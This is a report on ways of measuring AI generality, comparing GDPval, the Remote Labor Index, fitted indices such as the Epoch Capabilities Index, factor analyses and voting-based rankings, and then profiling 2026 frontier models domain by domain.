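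The index weights its indicators explicitly, unlike AI schemes that simply count tasks. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight, so each of the two health indicators counts three times as much as each of the six living-standards indicators. Being deprived on both health indicators is enough to count as poor, but being deprived on five of the six living-standards indicators is not.

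### Coverage of paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This is a coverage rule, and it suggests a natural set of weights. If *w*ᵢ is what people pay for task *i*, coverage by value is the total price of the tasks a system passes divided by the total price of them all:

coverage by value = Σ *w*ᵢ (over tasks passed) / Σ *w*ᵢ (over all tasks)

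Two benchmarks come closest to measuring this kind of coverage. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the first, *GDPval*, at OpenAI. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that have the highest total earnings and are mainly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the work, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation.

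A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human's without being told which is which. The headline figure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6% on a public set of 220 tasks.

The second benchmark is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from researchers mainly at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans, music editing and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients on the platform Upwork. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI passes if most of them think that its work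 meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in 2025, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

Mazeika and colleagues also recorded what each project cost, so their results give coverage both by number and by value:

| Agent (2025) | Projects passed | Share of projects | Value of projects passed | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
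| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |

Grok 4 passed one more project than GPT-5, but its projects were worth less in total, so GPT-5 ranks higher when projects are weighted by value. All four agents passed projects that were cheaper than average. These rankings could easily change because the agents passed so few projects. The most expensive projects cost over $10,000, and one of those would be worth more than five times everything Manus completed.

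The choice of weights would matter at higher scores too. The median project cost $200, so the cheaper half of the 240 can't have cost more than $24,000 in total, or 17% of the $143,991 that all of them cost. A system could therefore complete most of the projects and still cover less than a fifth of their value. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" could refer to either the number of tasks or their value.

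Prices are also an unstable basis for a level. In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues warn that the economic value of tasks varies by time and place and that advanced AI will probably change it profoundly. If AI makes logo design nearly free, logo design will count for little in the total, and a system that does it well could cover a smaller share of current economic value as a result of its own success. Fixing prices at a past date avoids this, but the level then measures an economy that no longer exists. Their 2024 paper adds that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price.

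### The latest results

Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9% wins or ties on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. For some newer models, the published figure comes from a variant called GDPval-AA. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, for instance, gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA. This score is an Elo rating, which ranks models by their results against each other. It can't be converted to a share of tasks unless a human is rated on the same scale.

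Scale Labs, which runs the human grading for the Remote Labor Index, now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% (51 of 240 projects). GPT-6 Astra is second with 20.83% (50 projects), and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 17.92% (43 projects). Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence interval. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error on a score of 21% would be about 5 points either way.

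An earlier result shows how missing tasks can affect a coverage score. In July, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. According to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The score was therefore 35 out of 218. Depending on the 22 missing projects, the score on all 240 could have been anywhere from 14.6% to 23.8%. The current score is 15.8%, or 38 out of 240, which suggests that the model passed three of the 22.

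### Why two measures of the same model differ so much

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the model scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Under a majority rule, it would pass on GDPval and fail on the Remote Labor Index, although both benchmarks are lists of paid work.

The most likely reason is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI, describes GDPval as mostly research and writing, usually producing documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index leans toward multimedia, partly because its makers chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts, but that such work makes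 up a small share of the index's projects.

A difference in the mix of tasks can account for a very large gap between benchmark scores. A hypothetical model that passes 85% of text tasks and 5% of multimedia tasks would score 81% on a benchmark with 95% text tasks and 5% multimedia tasks, but 9% if those proportions were reversed. Both scores can accurately describe the same uneven abilities.

Length doesn't seem to be a second reason the freelance projects are hard, although they take about four times as long on average and Brand and Burnham point to length as a factor. When researchers at the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long people had needed, the models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Length may still matter for other kinds of work, such as coding.

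The two benchmarks also set the depth cut-off differently. A GDPval grader only has to decide which piece of work is better, or call it a tie. If a model's work were indistinguishable from a second professional's and graders never called a tie, it would win half of the comparisons, so parity on GDPval is nearer 50% than 100%. The Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept, and one corrupt file or truncated video can make a project fail. In the first round, evaluators found incomplete work in 36% of the AI's deliverables and corrupted files in 18%.

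A small change in strictness can change coverage a lot when many results are near the cut-off. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. One of the model's deliverables included an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. Evaluators had to open the 3D file to notice. Even with this more lenient judge, GPT-5.5 scored far below 84.9%, so strictness alone can't explain the gap.

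Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard shows the effect of a cut-off more clearly, because it gives both a pass rate and an average score for the same 122 tasks. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but averages 77.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 30.3% and averages 48.4%, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash, run with the same software, passes 29.5% and averages 58.9%. Sol passes one more task than MiniMax's model but averages 10.5 points less, presumably because MiniMax's model has more near misses.

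Finally, the software around a model affects its score. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents on the Remote Labor Index had an hour per project and few relevant programs. In the 2026 tests, an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from better tools and larger budgets, though paying users can get these too.

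Neither benchmark covers the whole economy. GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work involving a client or a team. If the two were combined, a model's coverage would depend on how they were weighted. If GPT-5.5's rate on GDPval held for all 1,320 tasks, pooling them with the Remote Labor Index's 240 freelance projects would give it a coverage of 73%. Weighting the benchmarks equally would give it 46%, short of a majority.

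## Fitted indices and rankings across many benchmarks

GPT-5.5 has results on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so anyone can average the two. But most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks in use, and rarely the same few. Simple averages would therefore favor models that weren't tested on the hard benchmarks. A fitted index avoids this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together.

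### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model *m* has one fitted ability, *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *i* has a difficulty, *D*ᵢ, and a slope, *a*ᵢ. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score(*m*, *i*) = σ( *a*ᵢ (*C*ₘ − *D*ᵢ) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

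The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs as ability passes that point.

A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

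The method can compare models that share no test. In an invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | not tested | 50% | 4 |

X scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0. Y scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its ability is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. Y scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2 above Y's ability, or 4. Z scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 4. The fit also predicts the missing scores, which are 98% for Z on the easy benchmark and 2% for X on the hard one.

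A real model's scores can differ as widely as Y's. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini an index of about 142 and lists its scores as 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. A single ability can account for both scores because the two benchmarks differ in difficulty.

### What a fitted ability does with a zero

Suppose a model takes ten benchmarks, all with a slope of 1 and known difficulties. It scores 50% on nine of them, as its ability predicts, and zero on the tenth. The table shows how far that zero lowers its mean score and its fitted ability, depending on the score its ability predicts for the tenth.

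| Expected score on the tenth | Change in mean score | Change in ability, fitted to scores | Change in ability, fitted to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5.0 points | −0.20 | −0.69 |
| 95% | −9.5 points | −0.09 | −0.99 |
| 99% | −9.9 points | −0.02 | −1.15 |

The third column follows Ho and colleagues in minimising squared errors in the scores themselves. With this method, a failure counts less the more surprising it is. The curve is almost flat near 99%, so even a large cut in ability would barely lower the predicted score, and the fit leaves the score of zero unexplained. A model that fails completely at something other models do easily keeps nearly all of its fitted ability, which is nearly the opposite of what the minimum rule would do.

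The last column uses the same curve but measures errors in log-odds. In *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices, Zhu (2026) converted each score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), before fitting. A zero has no log-odds, so Zhu replaced it with 0.1%. On this scale a zero produces a very large error, which grows with the score the curve predicts. As with the geometric mean, the choice of substitute affects the result. Using 1% instead of 0.1% would change the middle row from −0.99 to −0.75.

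So "one ability per model" doesn't settle how much a weakness costs. That depends on a technical choice about errors that few readers of a leaderboard would think to check. (In a full fit, the zero would also shift the tenth benchmark's own difficulty and slope a little.)

Under either method, a weakness that no benchmark tests does not lower a model's score. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index, but those four need not cover every kind of ability. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, for example, would have the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general index of 160.

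### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that runs its own tests of AI models, is a plain weighted average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight on each of four categories:

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
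| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | business projects with many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across office applications | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
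| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | factual recall (10%) and not inventing answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | expert-level questions | 10% |

Eight of the evaluations give percentages. AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, which the company converts with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000 by definition, so it scores 25% on this part, which adds 3.75 points to its index score.

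Every model takes the same nine tests, so the index needs no estimate of difficulty. High scores on some tests can fully offset low scores on others, so a model that couldn't code at all could still score 75. Within some tests, though, the marking is close to a minimum rule. FrontierCode gives zero if the code fails any of its blocking checks, AutomationBench-AA gives zero if the model breaks any guardrail, and GDP.pdf requires an answer to meet every criterion.

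The index is mostly text and in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, so a model can be poor at all three without losing much. (Some of the nine evaluations do include images.)

### Neither scale has a point marked "general"

The equation behind the ECI doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to set the scale themselves, and gave WinoGrande, an old and easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, though 0 and 100 would have fit the data equally well.

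People who use Epoch's capabilities index have to explain its units by comparing models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper evaluating language models tested models 10.45 points behind the best then available. For scale, it compares this gap with the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. A reply posted under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, apparently from Epoch, acknowledges that no value of the index corresponds to AGI and that the index has no human baseline.

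One remedy is to put people on the scale as extra test-takers, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab does in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. A model matches the "Domain Expert" group on this scale when it matches experts' accuracy on closed-ended benchmark questions, and the lab cautions that models don't exceed experts in every respect.

A single scale also fits people badly, because some tests that are hard for models are easy for people, and vice versa. For example, a person might score 12% on the "easy" benchmark from the earlier example and 88% on the "hard" one. Ability estimates of −1.8 and 5.8 fit those scores equally well, but neither comes close to predicting both scores.

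The spacing of a fitted scale is also less reliable than its order. In the example, suppose Y had seen some of the easy benchmark's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%. With that score, Y's ability would be 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty 3 and Z's ability 3. Z would drop a full unit even though its own results had not changed, but the order X, Y, Z would stay the same.

In real data, Zhu found that leaving out six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). But it cut the part of the estimated price fall that came from rising capability to about half under two of the three statistical treatments. Such a change would have little effect on a level defined as "at least as able as GPT-5", but it might shift one defined as "20 points above GPT-5".

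The Artificial Analysis index does have fixed endpoints, but 100 means only full marks on nine tests chosen because they are hard for current models. Once models do well on them, the company changes the tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the weights toward tasks in which a model works as an agent. In August, when Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63, Artificial Analysis reported that a patch that included better grading had raised scores slightly. Version 5, announced at the end of October, dropped five of the nine evaluations in the August version. A pass mark of 60 would have meant something different after each revision.

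### How much does one number lose?

A single number loses little information if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest, and mostly they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate nearly as strongly as pairs from the same category. Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with much newer ones.

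In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026. It contained 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and Zhu kept the 421 that had enough scores. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. In these data it carries 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu had fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, mostly about the variance that benchmarks share with one another:

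| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | more than 50% of shared variance | 74.5%: passed |
| That factor reflects release dates | dates explain at least 30% of it, more than of any other factor | 50.5%: passed |
| | removing dates lowers its share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points: failed |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | a separate factor remains after removing dates | one general factor only: failed |
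| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | a reliable improvement, on most of the four economic benchmarks | passed with linear methods |

The failure by 0.1 points is very weak evidence, because the uncertainty interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7. The last two results are more informative. GDPval and three other economic benchmarks don't form a distinct factor, but an average of the other benchmarks doesn't fully capture them. The average explains 77% of the variation in a held-out economic benchmark, while three factors explain 81%. Methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, gave the opposite result.

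A gain of 4 percentage points is small. One number seems mostly sufficient for ranking models in general, but it is less useful for identifying a particular model's weaknesses.

Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, found a similar dominant component and a second of borderline significance. The first explained only about half the variance in this larger collection, which covered more kinds of task and had more missing scores that needed to be estimated. Models score high on the second if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the component was named "Claudiness".

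Burnham uses this to distinguish two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the others, so a developer who raises it improves the model across the board. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters when awarding a level, because a high index is much evidence of untested abilities only in the deep world. Burnham counts the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

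In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models. They compared six structures that might underlie the models' answers to six benchmarks, ranging from a single general factor to six unrelated factors. They chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and worse on the factor specific to a test of loosely structured reasoning. Those two changes would partly cancel out in an overall score.

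Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by the general factor, after adjusting for noise such as who had submitted each model. Only one model in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Many entries are variants of the same few base models, so the leaders were probably already close together. Still, a cut-off near the top of such a list would select almost entirely different models depending on how the scores are combined.

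The number of factors isn't settled. Zhu cites earlier studies that found one, three and eight factors. Those studies used different models, benchmarks and rules for deciding which factors to keep.

### An ability that every model lacks

A strong common factor can coexist with a complete gap in every model. Factor methods look at differences between models, and an ability that all of them lack produces no differences. Here are four invented models:

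| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 0 |

The first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance, because mathematics and coding scores rise in step and memory scores never vary. It would also account for 100% if all four models had full marks for memory, so the percentage can't be used to tell whether they have perfect memory or none.

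GPT-4 and GPT-5 come close to this case. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so that domain contributed nothing to the difference between them. An analysis like Zhu's can't include a benchmark on which every model scores zero, because it divides each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation, which would be zero.

If every model scores zero on a benchmark, a fitted index gives the benchmark a very high difficulty and barely changes its estimates of the models' abilities. Similarly, Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. Difficulty here means difficulty for the models in the data, so a task that any child could do would count as extremely hard if no model could do it.

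Adding a test-taker who has the missing ability makes the gap visible. If a person with 50 for mathematics, 20 for coding and 90 for memory joins the four models, the first component's share drops from 100% to about 71%, and memory contributes the most to that component. Zhu's 79.4% therefore describes how AI models differ from one another, not how far they are from people.

### Benchmarks as voters

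Some rules discard the scores and keep only each benchmark's ranking of the models. They treat the benchmarks as voters and the models as candidates. This avoids having to put different tasks on a common scale, but it introduces the problems of voting.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, state the theorem for AI evaluation. With at least three models and two voters, no rule can do all of the following:

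- accept every possible combination of rankings and return one consistent ranking;
- place A above B whenever every voter does;
- decide the order of A and B only from how each voter orders those two;
- avoid giving one voter the power to decide every comparison.

The simplest rule, majority voting on each pair, fails by going round in circles. Gordienko and colleagues give a case from HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model evaluations, in which the voters are three measures of performance on formal logic questions:

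| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No ranking of the three models is consistent with all three results.

An average of scores isn't subject to the theorem because it uses the size of each lead as well as the order.

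Gordienko and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Zhang and Hardt, who used Arrow's theorem to identify a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. If the models rank in the same order on every task, the overall ranking is stable, but the extra tasks add nothing to it. If the order differs between tasks, the extra tasks add information, but a small change in the list of models can reorder the overall ranking. This trade-off complicates measuring generality, because breadth requires tasks that differ.

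Relaxing the theorem's first condition can avoid the problem, because real rankings may never form the combinations that cause it. In one safe pattern, called "single-peaked" rankings, the models can be lined up so that each voter has a favourite position and likes models less the further they lie from it on either side. Voters who care about size, for example, might each prefer a different size of model, but none would rank a medium one below both a small and a large one. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on such rankings never produces a cycle.

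Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures across 57 school and professional subjects. The rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 1,426 of the combinations (41%). The share was 99% when all the measures were versions of accuracy and 33% when at least one was response time or length.

Those results don't show that different benchmarks, treated as voters, would avoid the theorem's problem, because the voters were measures such as accuracy and speed within one subject. Even these measures avoided the problem almost completely only where they were near-copies of one another, much as the trade-off between diversity and stability would suggest.

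### How a new model reorders two others

A common ranking rule is the mean win rate, which HELM's 2023 paper used. On each benchmark, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. The rule averages these shares over the benchmarks:

mean win rate = (1/*n*) Σ (models beaten on benchmark *i*) / (*M* − 1)

where *n* is the number of benchmarks and *M* the number of models. Suppose A beats B on three benchmarks out of five, and then a model C joins the list:

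| Benchmarks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Mean win rates | **A 60%**, B 40% | A 60%, **B 70%**, C 20% |

B overtakes A, although neither model has changed and C loses to B on every benchmark. B's win rate rises on the first three benchmarks because it beats C there. On the last two, C scores between B and A, so B gains a win and A doesn't. This breaks Arrow's third condition, since the order of A and B now depends on C.

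The same thing happens with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, response time and length. This method always gives the same order as the mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth, and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

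*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens when the voters are tasks. The experiment started with two randomly chosen systems from GLUE, an older collection of language tests, and added others one at a time until there were 30. Under the Borda rule, which ranks systems by average position, the added systems changed the order of the original pair about 8 times per run. They changed it about 3 times under rules based on pairwise majorities, and never under the arithmetic mean.

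The choice of rule also changed how people ranked against machines. GLUE includes a human baseline among the systems it ranks. When Rofin and colleagues replaced the average score with a voting rule, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. It came second under two of the rules because people had the best score on several tasks.

Even a stable ranking isn't enough to determine a model's level, since the best of several weak models still comes first. Requiring a fixed win rate doesn't solve this, because a win rate depends on which models are compared. A model that beats 5 of 10 rivals has a win rate of 50%. If 10 models that it always beats join the list, its win rate rises to 75% with no improvement in the model.

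Artificial Analysis limits this kind of drift by freezing each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index. A human percentile in DeepMind's scheme is also a win rate, but against a fixed sample of people, so releasing another AI model can't change it.

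## Which current models count as general under each rule

Most of these rules need a full profile, and GPT-5 still seems to be the newest model with one on the ten domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its ten-domain scores for a frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 tests. Newer profiles exist for other lists, such as the 17 benchmarks in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, but those lists don't match the ten domains.

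The strongest publicly available models are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Grading them requires building a profile of each from separate tests. Some of those tests cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months earlier, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, so this report uses the older model's scores as a rough lower limit for the newer one.

### The evidence by domain

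The AGI Society collected the GPT-6 Astra scores for knowledge, mathematics and computer use in the table below. The mathematics and vision entries for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Ability | GPT-5's score | Evidence on newer models | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 90 | GPT-6 Astra: 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The questions are for experts |
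| Mathematics | 100 | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Fable 5.2: formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | Far beyond a well-educated adult |
| Coding and computer use | not one of the ten | GPT-6 Astra: 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench | None given with these scores |
| Reasoning about new problems | 70 | ARC-AGI-3: 97% to 100% with the provider's memory software, 50% to 81% without it | 100% is a typical person who finished |
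| Vision | 40 | Improved in Fable 5.2, but still the main source of leading models' errors on everyday questions | People find most of those questions easy |
| Hearing | 60 | Fable 5.2 accepts text and images and produces only text | Most adults can follow speech |
| Memory across sessions | 0 | GPT-6 Astra doesn't carry its notes from one task to the next | People do this routinely |
| Learning on the job | 0 (part of memory storage) | GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than a typical finisher on 96% of levels | Better within a game, worse between games |

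Knowledge and mathematics now do little to separate models under the ten-domain scheme, because GPT-5 already had full or nearly full marks in both. A model gains nothing extra by proving hard theorems, and coding isn't one of the ten domains. Much of what has impressed people since 2025 would therefore not raise the total. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed something similar in ordinary use, finding that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but is worth its price on difficult, complex or long tasks.

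Reasoning about new problems has changed the most. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the September model with about 500 members of the public, whom the Foundation did not select for experience with puzzles. With OpenAI's own memory software, Astra needed slightly less than half as many actions per level, on average, as the typical finisher. (This counts moves rather than money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.)

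There is less evidence on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage by checking, for example, whether a system keeps applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Astra invents a compact notation for each unfamiliar game but drops it afterwards, so nothing accumulates across tasks. The consultancy Forrester writes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that today's models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or build the shared context that a colleague does. Both accounts are descriptions, not scores. The models' storage scores may no longer be zero, but full marks for any of the three would be surprising.

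Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its only output, so by itself Fable 5.2 would score 0 in hearing, where GPT-5 scored 60.

Some abilities appear only when a user asks for them. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem with the literature website in minutes, but only after Mollick complained. Aguilera Briones points out that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough. A grader could therefore score either the first version of the website or the final one, depending on whether they accept prompting.

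### Do memory software and other add-ons count?

On ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results with the standard software, and ARC Prize's leaderboard gives the higher ones:

| Model | Standard software | Provider's own memory software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
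| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% presumably comes from the provider's setup, as the other two figures in that column do. Fable leads in one column and Astra in the other. Fable is 31 points ahead of Argon with the standard software, but the two are level with the provider's setup.

The standard software lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write, but discards its unwritten reasoning after each action. The other setup keeps that reasoning between actions and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI complained about the difference in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels. ARC Prize replied that its standard approach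 leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

A middling score like Argon's 49.8% probably comes from a mix of levels the model played well and levels it never worked out, rather than from slow play in every game. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

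The Foundation now publishes both results. It regards the standard software as the way to compare providers, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to grade the whole system, and add that the human brain has specialised modules too. But they concede that this awkwardly makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on the software around it, as if people became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

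The provider's software seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after every action has a handicap they didn't have. A third setup also seems less fair, because Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners, while the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

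None of this fills the gap in long-term memory. Software that preserves reasoning during a game lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning, but a user who comes back next month needs the model to remember this month's conversation. An assessor could reasonably count the software toward reasoning and still give a low mark for memory storage.

An assessor should take all of a model's scores from one configuration. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 takes nearly four minutes to begin an answer, which would give it a very low score for simple reaction time in the speed domain. At a lower setting, it would presumably start sooner but reason less well. A profile that combined the best scores from each setting would describe a system that nobody can use. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which is a sensible way to avoid this problem.

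Results from different models shouldn't be mixed either. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of the claims about AGI. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly distinguishes the two models, since the discovery is evidence about OpenAI's research but not about the model readers can use.

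Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. If a task list included work that those safeguards block, a grader who counted refusals as failures would rate Fable below Mythos, even though their abilities are identical.

### The rules applied to three models

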